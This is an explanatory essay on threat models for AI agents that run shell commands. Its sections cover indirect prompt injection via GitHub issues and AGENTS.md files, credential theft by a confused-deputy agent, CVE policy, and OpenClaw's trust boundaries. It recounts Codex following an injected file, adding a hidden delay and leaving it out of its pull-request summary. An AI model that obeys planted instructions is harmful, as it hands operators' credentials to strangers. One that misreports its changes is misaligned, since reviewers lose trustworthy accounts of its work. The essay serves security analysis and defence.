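# When an AI agent's core feature counts as a vulnerability: threat models for agents that run commands

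## How can an outsider steer an AI agent that runs commands?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Coding agents are the most familiar kind. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot take a request in plain language, then search a project's files, edit them and run programs until the job is done. They do much of this through the shell, the text interface that passes commands to an operating system. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) observes that office work increasingly needs the shell too, since an agent can use it to search a folder, convert PDFs and process data with small scripts.

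A shell command can do whatever the account that runs it can do. A coding agent that runs commands can therefore delete a folder, read a password file or upload data to a server, and its users usually want it to be able to, because software development involves all of these tasks. This becomes dangerous when someone else chooses the commands, and that person may only need to write something that the agent will later read. Vendors, researchers and security assessors disagree about whether this is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that the vendor should fix, or a feature that worked as designed for the wrong person. Much of the disagreement depends on how text becomes a command.

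### From a request to a command

Engineers call this process the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it runs in OpenAI's Codex. When the user types a request, the agent software builds a longer text around it, called the prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may touch and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each message in the prompt has a role label that indicates how much weight it should have. From most to least weight, the labels are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output).

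The model responds to this text with more text, which is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software executes. A call to Codex's shell tool specifies a command and can also set a working folder and a time limit. The model cannot run the command itself. The agent software runs it, normally with the permissions of the user who started the software, then appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. In Bolin's example, a user wants to add a diagram to a project's README, its introductory page. The model first requests a command that prints the file, and the software runs it and adds the file's contents to the prompt.

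An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it answers. File contents, web pages and command output all go into the same prompt as the user's request. The prompt grows with each pass, and the earlier text stays intact at the front until the prompt gets so long that Codex has to condense it, so a sentence that entered early can still influence a command much later.

### A stranger's bug report

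Suppose the maintainer of a public software project on the code-hosting site GitHub asks a coding assistant to fix an issue, which is a bug report that anyone with a GitHub account can file. A stranger wrote the issue, and most of it describes a real fault, but one passage contains an instruction to read a credential, such as a password or an access token, from the maintainer's machine and send it to an address the stranger controls.

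The assistant fetches the issue, and the issue's text joins the prompt. The model then makes a sensible tool call to open the faulty source file. A few passes through the loop later, it makes one tool call that reads the credential and another that sends it away. The software executes each call as usual. The assistant also fixes the bug, and the maintainer may notice nothing when reading the closing message.

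| Component | What it did | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Published a stranger's text and delivered it on request | Collecting bug reports from the public |
| Agent software | Put the issue into the prompt and executed the tool calls that came back | Connecting the model to tools |
| Model | Produced tool calls that matched instructions in the prompt | Turning text into useful actions |
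| Operating system | Let the command open the credential file | Giving programs the access that the user's account has |
| Network connection | Carried a request to an outside server | Reaching outside servers |

Every component did what its makers built it to do. Only the model's row is debatable, because developers train models to ignore passages like the stranger's. But training changes how often a model produces a given output without creating a rule that the rest of the software enforces, and the agent software had no instruction to treat this tool call differently from the one before it.

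*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) analyzes nearly the same case, with the instructions in a README instead of an issue, and also finds that the theft requires no software vulnerability. Goel describes an agent as a tuple, A = (M, T, E, P): the model, its tools, the environment in which they run, and the authority available there. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and is exercised through the tools, especially under the influence of text from outsiders. Fixing the maintainer's bug required the source code and a way to run tests. The credential was also in the environment, within reach of the shell, so P included it although nobody had decided to grant it. Security engineers call this ambient authority. Goel assumes from the outset that the infrastructure works correctly and that excessive privilege is the fundamental problem, which builds part of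 the conclusion into the premises. The framework therefore establishes that such a theft needs no bug, but it doesn't settle whether whoever granted the privilege is to blame.

People attempt this outside the laboratory, though not often. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched roughly 143 million GitHub issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but that an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated tests. One in five named the target's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had studied the project first. In July 2026, somebody filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. The report contained hidden instructions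 for the agent that looks for duplicate reports to use its shell tool in a way that would expose the project's access token. The count excludes attacks written in plain view, so the true number is probably higher.

### The parties, and what stands between them

In the example, the maintainer is the trusted operator, the person who installs, configures or legitimately commands the agent and may use all its powers. The maintainer is also the principal, the person or program on whose authority an action is taken. When the assistant presents the maintainer's token, GitHub treats the request as the maintainer's own. In a company, the operator and the principal can be different. Goel describes an enterprise assistant that works under the company's credentials, so an employee can use it to get source code that the employee's own account could not open.

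The stranger's issue is untrusted input, meaning any content the agent reads that someone other than a trusted operator can influence. Web pages, incoming email and the output of many tools are also untrusted input. Whether a file counts depends on who wrote it and whose agent is reading it. Nakibly and Babo point out that maintainers write a project's README and visitors' agents read it, while the public writes the issues and the maintainers' agents read those. A README that is the operator's own text for a maintainer's agent is therefore a stranger's text for a visitor's agent. Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of the company's security guidance, identifies the main difficulty as distinguishing the controlling user's commands from other information the agent has collected.

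A threat model records such assumptions by stating what is protected, from whom, what the attacker can do, and who or what is trusted. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with the assets, which for an agent include the integrity of its actions as well as its data. In their threat model for a shell agent, for example, Kim and colleagues trust the agent's configuration and assume that the adversary knows it. The adversary cannot see or alter the exchange between the agent and the model, but can alter some of the data that tools return and observe some effects of the agent's commands, such as a request arriving at a web server that the adversary runs. The stranger in the example needs only those two abilities.

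A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a process can reach. If the assistant's commands had run in a sandbox that held no credentials or blocked outgoing connections, the stranger would have received nothing, even if the model had produced the same tool calls. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that an attack that achieves little against a tightly confined agent can cause theft or unauthorised changes when the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

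Confinement has gaps. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Other tools that the user connects, such as those using the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard way to link AI applications to external tools), have to enforce their own limits. Good sandbox rules are also hard to write. Kim and colleagues give the example of a command that fetches a page from a public website. This is harmless unless the address contains confidential data, because the request then sends that data to the site. A fixed list has to either permit the site and risk a leak or block it and interfere with ordinary work.

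### Prompt injection

Security researchers call the stranger's method prompt injection, a term from 2022 for text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types text meant to override the operator's instructions, as when a customer tries to get a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules. In the indirect form, the text is in content the agent reads while working, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. The stranger's issue is indirect, and so is an email with hidden instructions for an assistant to forward the contents of an inbox. The direct form gains little against a coding agent on someone's own computer, since the person at the keyboard could run the command without the agent.

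Indirect injection works because a language model does not distinguish data from instructions, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The model only predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. It bases that prediction on all the text so far, including both the maintainer's request and the stranger's passage.

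*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much role labels help a model tell who is speaking. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. For the passages they followed most closely, the classifier gave the original speaker a probability of about 85 per cent with the correct labels, 83 per cent with no labels, and 85 per cent when the label named a different speaker. In these passages, who seemed to be speaking depended on the wording and hardly at all on the label. An attacker cannot change the labels but can choose the wording. In a separate test on agents with access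 to secrets, attacks succeeded more often the more strongly the model's internal activity placed the injected text in a trusted role.

### Why nobody can patch it like command injection

Classic command injection is a similar problem. A program takes input from a visitor, such as a file name, and inserts it into a command that it hands to the shell. Some characters have a special meaning to the shell, including one that ends a command and begins another. A visitor who includes that character in the "file name" can add a command of their own. The fault is at an identifiable place in the code, and the well-known fix is to pass the program and its arguments to the operating system as separate items, so that no shell interprets the visitor's text.

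SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases, has the same kind of remedy. David C explains that with parameterised queries, the database engine cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever the input contains. Such practices became standard only after years of breaches, but websites now rarely have the flaw.

The maintainer's assistant has no such place to make a repair. The attack did not depend on a special character, and a filter for suspicious phrases fails because an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly. The developer also cannot stop issues from influencing the model, because a good bug report is full of instructions (install this version, run that test, look at the third line of the output), and an assistant that could not act on them would be useless for the job. The harmful request arrives through the same channel as the helpful ones and in the same form. David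 C therefore prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which outsiders may always be able to talk into using its authority for them, and thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

Agents are also ordinary software, and their code can contain the older flaw as well. A vendor can patch that in the ordinary way.

### How far training has come

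Models have nevertheless become much harder to steer. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source (system messages first, then developers, users and tool output) and to ignore malicious instructions in tool output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes additional training against an automated attacker that keeps producing new injections. It rates Astra as OpenAI's most robust model up to then and reports large gains over its predecessor, although some attacks still succeeded in outside tests by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result up to then on a Gray Swan benchmark. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks from GitHub against five models, only a small, fast model carried out any of them.

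How well this holds against new kinds of attack is less clear. According to Ye and colleagues, a model that recognises where a text comes from would be protected whatever the wording, but they think current defences rely on having memorised what attacks usually look like. Their experiments used models that the leading companies have since replaced, so the newest ones may do better. But their worry fits a finding that Zorz (2026) reported in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*. Training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over.

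Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in June 2026 that the laboratories' efforts appear to make prompt injection attacks much harder, but that he would still not recommend deploying a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in the same month Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of generative AI architecture.

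When text in a public issue leads an agent to run a shell command that exposes a maintainer's credential, the maintainer needs to know whom to tell. The vendor could have required a further check before the agent ran the command. The maintainer could have kept the credential out of reach of an agent that reads strangers' text. If the vendor's documentation warned of prompt injection, the vendor can reply that the maintainer accepted that risk by using the product. The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility of developers, deployers and users. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't establish whether this loss came from a defect in the product, a fault in how the maintainer deployed it, or a known risk of using it.

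## When does an intended feature count as a vulnerability?

A vendor that receives a report of the maintainer's stolen credential has to decide whether it describes a vulnerability. The software industry's definitions of that word long predate AI agents, and they make no exception for products that work as their makers intended. But they refer to a security policy, and vendors and researchers often disagree about what that policy was.

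### The definitions

The CVE Program keeps the public register of vulnerabilities. It authorises organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to decide which reports belong in the register and to number them. Many are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. The rules they follow, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second is "a set of conditions or behaviors" that makes possible "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because only a semicolon joins the two parts, a reader can take the second as a restatement of the first or as an alternative to it. The stolen credential is plainly a loss of confidentiality, but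 it is harder to establish whether the theft also violated a policy, because the vendor may never have written one down.

MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains the CWE catalogue of weakness types, defines a weakness in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* as a condition in a component that, in some circumstances, "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is an instance of such a weakness in a particular product, where an attacker can exploit it to do harm. By these definitions, a language model's inability to separate data from instructions is a weakness that every agent inherits, but it is a vulnerability in a given agent only if an attacker can exploit it there to do harm. A vendor can therefore admit the weakness and deny the vulnerability without contradiction. The distinction is not always easy to draw, and MITRE once called it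 "a deep philosophical question".

The CVE Program's rules for deciding whether a vulnerability exists advise authorities not to count behaviour that has no security impact. Their first example of an impact is an increase in an attacker's access. The rules do not specifically mention intended behaviour. They also forbid authorities to accept or refuse a report solely because the product uses AI.

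The rules on default settings are the most relevant to the dispute over agents, and they changed in August 2026. The previous version, the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* of May 2025, simply advised authorities to treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. The new version keeps that advice and stresses defaults that surprise users or allow direct exploitation, but it also lets an authority decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is "consistently well-documented and widely-known". Both versions advise against counting a well-documented change that an authorised user makes away from the default. Running shell commands without asking is therefore more likely to count as a vulnerability if the agent does so by default than if its user turned the prompts off. The revision gives vendors more room than before, but only if people know about the default, so a warning deep in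 the manual would hardly be enough.

Suppliers usually decide first whether their product has a vulnerability. If a supplier decides that it does, other authorities in the CVE programme should agree, but no matching rule tells them to agree when the supplier decides that it does not. When a supplier declines to assign a CVE number to a problem that is already public, a higher body in the programme, called a Root, must decide for itself, so a vendor's reply that the product works as designed can be appealed. An authority that still cannot decide after an honest effort should assign a number, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. A CVE number is therefore weaker evidence of a vulnerability than it looks, since the authority that assigned it may have been unsure.

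### The "by design" argument

A vendor that closes a report as "by design" or "expected behaviour" relies on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The operator gave the agent the ability to run commands.
2. The agent used only the abilities that the operator had given it.
3. The attack crossed no boundary that the vendor had promised to enforce.
4. Therefore the product has no vulnerability.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that an attack reveals a vulnerability only if it crosses a promised boundary. Some limit like this is necessary, because a disk-formatting tool can destroy a company's records, and nobody wants to assign a CVE number to that as a flaw in the tool. But the CVE definition includes implicit policies, so a test that counts only promises is narrower than that definition.

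The first premise is partly true in the maintainer's case. The maintainer wanted an agent that could run commands, but never decided to give it the credential. Even when an owner grants a permission deliberately, they grant it for a purpose. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, describes a personal assistant that reads local files and sends email so that it can circulate summaries before meetings. An attacker who gets it to send private files to an outside address uses the same two permissions for a purpose the owner never approved. Exporting data to a temporary file and emailing a file can each be harmless, but together they can be used to steal data.

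The second premise, that the agent stayed within its granted permissions, is true, but it is also true of the software in almost every successful attack. When an attacker exploits SQL injection, the database runs a query that the website had permission to make. A note in MITRE's *CWE-441*, the catalogue entry for programs that unwittingly act for someone else, explains that in buffer overflows, command injection and other familiar flaws, the vulnerable program already has the authority to run code or open files, and the attacker causes it to use that authority in an unexpected way. If staying within granted permissions meant that a program had no vulnerability, most entries in the CVE register would not count as vulnerabilities.

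### Hardy's compiler

Such a program is called a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Hardy's colleagues later made the compiler collect statistics and write them to a file in SYSX, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held Tymshare's billing records. Then a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had the license, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

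All three premises of the "by design" argument fit this story. Tymshare had granted the licence, the compiler used nothing else, and the story mentions no promise that the debugging option would spare the billing file. Yet a customer destroyed records they had no permission to touch. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from both the customer who ran it and Tymshare, which had licensed it, and had no way to keep the two apart. It therefore used Tymshare's authority for the customer's purpose.

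The coding agent is in the compiler's position. It holds the maintainer's authority over files, the network and GitHub, and the stranger's issue has the role of the file name that the customer typed. The operating system checks whether the maintainer's account may read the credential, which it may, but not who prompted the agent to read it. The agent's case is worse than the compiler's in one respect, because the stranger was never entitled to direct the agent, whereas Tymshare's customer was entitled to run the compiler and choose an output file.

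Hardy's story is less helpful on who should answer for the loss. In *The Confused Deputy*, he argues that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. Similarly, an agent may be safe on a machine with no secrets and become dangerous when someone connects it to a public issue tracker and a valuable credential. But Tymshare both changed the compiler and granted the licence, whereas a coding agent's vendor and its maintainer each contribute only part of the dangerous setup.

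Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply to agents. Tymshare first tried adding rules about which files a program could open, but each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The conditions eventually required fourteen logical "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not have handed one to the compiler. Giving an agent narrow tokens, such as one that opens a single project, limits what a successful attack gains. But the stranger supplies only words, and the agent already holds the maintainer's tokens, so the model can still use them for the stranger.

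MITRE's entry offers a way to tell a dangerous intermediary from an ordinary one. Passing requests along is often a program's whole job, so MITRE treats it as a vulnerability only under three conditions:

- The program has different access from the party making the request.
- The attacker cannot make the request to the target directly.
- The attacker can produce a request that the program does not explicitly intend to forward on that party's behalf.

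The stranger's theft easily meets the first two. The last one is harder to judge, because a maintainer wants the agent to follow some of the instructions in a bug report, such as installing a certain version or running a certain test. Sending away a credential is clearly not something the maintainer wants. Installing an unfamiliar package because the report recommends it is much less clear, and two careful assessors could disagree.

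Researchers now treat the confused deputy as a standard danger for agents. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, lists it among the threats that appear once an agent can act through tools. It is therefore something to check for in every product, but its inclusion in the survey doesn't show that a given product is vulnerable.

### Policies that nobody wrote down

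A vendor can accept Hardy's point and still rely on the third premise. It can concede that the agent was confused but argue that it never promised to prevent this, so the attacker broke no boundary. This is a reasonable position for a maker of general-purpose tools, because customers can think of any number of protections after a loss, and no company can build or test for all of them.

*Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (Christey and Harris, 2009), a draft that MITRE published without officially endorsing it, distinguishes the policy a developer intends from the policy the code implements. Each policy gives an actor a "control sphere", the set of things the actor can reach or do. Suppose *I* is the intended set and *M* is the set the product makes available. The protection is correct when *M* = *I* and needlessly strict when *M* is only a part of *I*. It has a vulnerability when *M* contains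 everything in *I* and more (*I* ⊊ *M*).

For the stranger, *I* contains publishing a bug report and having someone read it, but not running commands on the maintainer's computer. *M* does contain running those commands whenever the model complies with a hostile passage. The vendor's reply amounts to claiming that *I* has no definite content unless the vendor has published it.

Christey and Harris reject that claim with the example of a web page that displays visitors' messages. No document forbids messages that contain scripts, which are small programs that run in other people's browsers. But the page's code includes a filter meant to remove scripts, so anyone can infer that the programmer intended to keep them out. The filter is incomplete, so the page enforces a weaker policy than the programmer intended, and that gap is a flaw even though nobody had promised anything. An agent's controls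 support the same kind of inference. If an agent asks before it runs a command, its maker evidently intends commands to need a person's consent.

Vendors also train models to ignore hostile instructions, but a failure of that training does not necessarily break a policy. Under the CVE Program's current rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. The 2025 wording made an exception for a product that explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed to do so. Under both versions, bypassing a guardrail that lowers risk without guaranteeing protection need not count as a vulnerability. How vendors apply that idea to prompt injection is a separate dispute.

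The rules on physical attacks are similar. Authorities should not count an attack by someone holding the device unless the product has a feature, claim or policy that defends against it. For example, if a phone erases itself after repeated failed logins, a way around that feature is a vulnerability. An assessor therefore needs more than a customer's disappointment to establish an implicit policy. The evidence comes from the product's controls, its documentation and the ordinary ways people use it.

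Christey and Harris also allow the operator's intentions to count alongside the developer's, but a vendor cannot know every operator's unstated expectations. Abaev and colleagues try to infer these expectations from how an agent is used. Their system records the agent's tool calls during a trial period, derives rules about acceptable inputs and sequences of calls, and checks later calls against those rules. The method assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial, and it may later mistake a legitimate but rare task for a violation. Still, it turns an unstated policy into one that software can enforce and people can read.

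### Shells, macros and the airtight hatchway

This dispute predates AI agents. A command shell deletes whatever its user tells it to delete, and nobody reports that as a flaw. In 2014, researchers discovered that Bash, the usual shell on Linux systems, would run commands hidden in certain settings that other programs passed to it. Some web servers filled those settings with text from visitors, so a stranger could run commands on the server. The flaw, Shellshock, received a CVE number at once. Bash's purpose was to run commands in both cases, but Shellshock gave web visitors a power meant only for the server's own users.

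Microsoft Office macros are small programs inside documents, which businesses use to automate their spreadsheets. Criminals have emailed malicious ones since the 1990s. For many years Office warned people before it ran a macro, and a person who clicked through the warning was using a documented feature. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros by default in files from the internet. Macros remained a feature, but the block created a boundary, and Microsoft has since issued CVE numbers and patches for flaws that let files evade the mark showing where they came from.

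A documented feature can also become a vulnerability with no change to the code, so "by design" can stop being a good answer even when it is accurate. *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE* (practiceoverflow, 2026; RCE is remote code execution) gives the example of Log4j, a Java logging library. Log4j could look up outside resources that a log message referred to, and its documentation described this. In 2021 people realised that strangers could trigger the lookup on any server that logged their text. The CVE Program's rules let authorities recognise new vulnerabilities when computing power or attitudes change, and they mention the unencrypted network protocols that engineers once found acceptable.

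The best-known argument on the vendors' side comes from Raymond Chen, a long-serving Microsoft programmer who writes about Windows. Chen has spent years collecting security reports that assume the attacker already has the access the attack is supposed to provide. He files them under a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a character about to be thrown into space had a plan, but "it rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway". In a typical report, a person with administrator rights puts a file in a protected folder, and Windows then runs that person's program with administrator rights, so the person gains no new rights.

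The resulting test compares what the attacker could do before the attack with what they can do after it. If the attacker can do nothing new, the report does not describe a vulnerability, however alarming the demonstration. This agrees with the CVE Program's use of increased access as an example of security impact. The test also correctly identifies the vulnerability in Hardy's story, because the compiler let the customer write to a billing file that they could not write to before.

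### NVIDIA's report on Codex

In 2025, OpenAI and NVIDIA argued over a case that shows how the test works on an agent. Many projects have an AGENTS.md file that tells coding agents about the project's conventions, and Codex followed it as trusted guidance. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes how NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI products to find their faults, exploited this.

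The team built a small program that depended on a malicious library, which the team had also written. A developer asked Codex to change the program's greeting. Codex began the task in an isolated environment without internet access, and the build step ran the library's code, as it would for any library. That code wrote its own AGENTS.md instruction file. Codex followed the file, added an unwanted five-minute delay to the program, and didn't mention the delay in the summary of its pull request, the proposed change it submits for review. No control checked who had written the instruction file, and a reviewer who relied on the summary would have missed the delay.

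NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 24 July OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary compromised library, and whether a reviewer would see the delay in the code diff. NVIDIA replied that an attack could adapt with the help of AI and that manual review of diffs has limits. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency and planned no changes. NVIDIA's post calls this "a fair assessment" but also describes the finding as a Codex vulnerability.

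Chen's test mostly supports OpenAI, because the attacker was already inside the security boundary. Before the attack, the library's author could run code and write files in the build environment, so the library could have altered the program's source directly. It could also have caused the delay when the finished program ran, since the program called the library. The library itself can't count as the vulnerability either, because the CVE Program's rules exclude general-purpose code that someone made malicious on purpose.

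What the attacker gained was a disguise. practiceoverflow objects that ordinary malware cannot tell a reviewing model to lie, and considers OpenAI's comparison with existing supply-chain risk correct but useless in practice. The objection has some force, because people who review an agent's work may rely on its summary. Still, the comparison of old and new code showed the delay to anyone who read it, and a summary is a weak place to put a security boundary. (practiceoverflow also has OpenAI responding within a day of publication. By NVIDIA's timeline, OpenAI had decided eight months earlier.)

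The verdict would change with a weaker attacker. If the library were only a testing tool that could write AGENTS.md but was absent from the finished program and could not alter its source, its author could use Codex to put code into a product that the library could not otherwise touch. The verdict would also change if a stranger with no code running anywhere could edit the file. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* covered a different demonstration against Codex, in which writable AGENTS.md files in project workflows carried persistent prompt injections. OpenAI responded by hardening its repository workflows and documenting AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. This response is consistent with its earlier decision if the new attack started from less access, but it also means that OpenAI can no longer defend Codex by calling the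 file trusted.

### Three facts about one command

Hardy's compiler, Chen's hatchway and the idea of an implicit policy each supply one of the facts that an assessor needs:

1. **Who caused the action?** This means the person whose words or choices determined it, which may not be the person whose account carried it out.
2. **What could that party already do without the agent?**
3. **Which separation between that party and the action did the product state or imply?**

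A finding is a vulnerability in the product when someone other than a trusted operator caused the action, gained a capability from it, and crossed a security boundary that the product stated or implied. If only the first two conditions hold, people may still be harmed, but the cause is the deployment or a weakness that the vendor has disclosed.

Suppose a command uploads a file containing an access token to an outside server, and the agent always runs it from the maintainer's account.

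| Who caused it | What that party could already do | Separation stated or implied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer, who is moving the project to a new build service | Upload the token by hand | None between the maintainer and the maintainer's own files | Intended capability |
| The author of a malicious library that already runs in the maintainer's account with network access | Read the token and upload it directly | The agent asks before it uploads files, but the library does not need the agent | No vulnerability in the agent; the maintainer has a compromised library |
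| A stranger, through a bug report | Only publish text | None: the maintainer switched off the approval prompts, and the documentation prominently warns that text the agent reads can then steer its commands | Unsafe deployment; probably no vulnerability in the product |
| A stranger, through a bug report | Only publish text | The product states that every upload needs the maintainer's approval, and the command ran without it | Vulnerability in the product |

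The library's case depends on what the library could access. If a sandbox had blocked the library's network access but not the agent's, the library's author would have gained the ability to send the token out through the agent. The assessor would then have to ask whether the product implied that the sandbox covered this route too.

People will argue most about the maintainer who switched off the approval prompts. The maintainer removed the control that separated the stranger from the command, after a clear warning, and the CVE Program advises against counting documented changes of that kind as vulnerabilities. Someone who takes Hardy's side can correctly point out that the stranger gained exactly as much as in the case where the approval failed, and that no warning in a manual gives a stranger permission to use somebody else's token. This is why the deployment was unsafe, even though the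 CVE Program's advice is not to count it.

The answer would be different if the agent had shipped with the prompts off. The setting would then be the vendor's choice, and a numbering authority should count it as a vulnerability if it surprised users or allowed direct exploitation. The vendor could argue that everyone knows how such agents behave, but an assessor would have to check that claim against the product's documentation and common use. For example, a vendor that advertises its agent for sorting bug reports from the public would struggle to argue that users should have expected that a bug report could lead to the theft of their credentials.

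## Whom does the threat model trust?

A finding counts as a vulnerability only if someone other than a trusted operator caused the action, so the verdict depends on who the trusted operators are. That varies even between deployments of the same code.

Suppose an agent runs shell commands for anyone who messages it, and a message asks for the files in a folder of contracts. The agent runs the same command in each of the following settings, but the source of the request differs. On a personal laptop, the sender owns the contracts and the agent is doing its job. In a company's chat channel, the sender may be a colleague who has no right to open the folder. On a hosted service, the sender may be a customer asking for another customer's contracts. In a build pipeline, which automatically runs tests and other jobs when somebody proposes a change to a software project, the request may be a sentence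 that a stranger wrote in the proposed change.

| Deployment | Who may command the agent | Whose text it reads | Whose credentials it holds | Separation that must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's own machine | The owner | The owner's, and that of anyone who writes the web pages, emails and files it opens | The owner's | Between the owner and everyone else |
| A team sharing an agent | Every member who can message it | The members' and their correspondents' | Often one company account | Between the team and outsiders, and between members if their permissions differ |
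| A hosted service with many customers | Each customer, within that customer's own space | Every customer's, and that of outsiders who write to them | Each customer's, and the host's own | Between one customer and another |
| An unattended build pipeline | The project's maintainers, through settings they wrote in advance | Any contributor's | The project's | Between a contributor's text and the project's credentials and machines |

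Vendors do not promise to enforce every separation in the last column. OpenClaw's makers have published detailed rules about which deployments they support.

### One boundary per gateway

Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Early in 2026, when the project was two months old, Willison noted in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that it had over 114,000 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, authenticates callers, applies the owner's policies and passes commands to the machine it runs on or to other devices the owner has paired with it.

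OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets one trust boundary per gateway. The boundary can contain a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who authenticates to the gateway or can edit its configuration files is a trusted operator. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares the agent's authority to use them. By default, the agent runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval. OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX" (user experience) and does not consider it a vulnerability by itself.

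These rules settle many reports in advance. For example, OpenClaw uses each conversation's session key only to route messages, though a researcher might take it for a permission that keeps users' conversations private from each other. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on its gateway, including other users' transcripts. One member of a team can therefore ask an agent what a colleague has told it, and OpenClaw closes reports of this without action. Teams can restrict this access or give members different roles, but OpenClaw describes the roles as collaboration guardrails and tells people who need real isolation to run separate gateways.

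Chen's hatchway test supports OpenClaw here. A trusted operator can already run commands on the machine that holds the transcripts, so reading one through the agent gives them no new access.

People can often message an agent without anyone having decided to trust them with a shell. OpenClaw's *Security* lists defaults that reduce this risk. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message, and group chats have to be on an approved list. A few workplace channels, such as ClickClack, deliberately trust everyone in the workspace by default. A contractor who joins such a workspace for one project can then use the agent's tools by messaging it.

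Many companies also aren't mutually trusting teams in OpenClaw's sense. An employer may deliberately give an engineer and a payroll clerk different permissions, but if they share an agent that works under one powerful account, each can reach what the other can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there, so security teams must check on whose behalf the agent is acting. Goel suggests on-behalf-of tokens, which limit the agent to the permissions of the person making the request but complicate administration and make the agent less autonomous. Showing the engineer the payroll files would cross a boundary for an agent built on such tokens, but not for one on a shared OpenClaw gateway.

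### A stolen gateway token

OpenClaw's rules exclude a great deal, but they still distinguish people who have authenticated to the gateway from people who have not. CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker bypass that distinction. GitHub's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's web control panel accepted a gateway address from a link without validating it, connected automatically and sent the user's stored token. An attacker who got the user to click a link or visit a malicious site could collect the token, connect to the user's real gateway with an operator's powers, change its sandbox and tool settings, and run code on the host.

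Restricting the gateway to local connections did not prevent the attack, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 and dates the fixed version to 30 January 2026. The control panel now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address.

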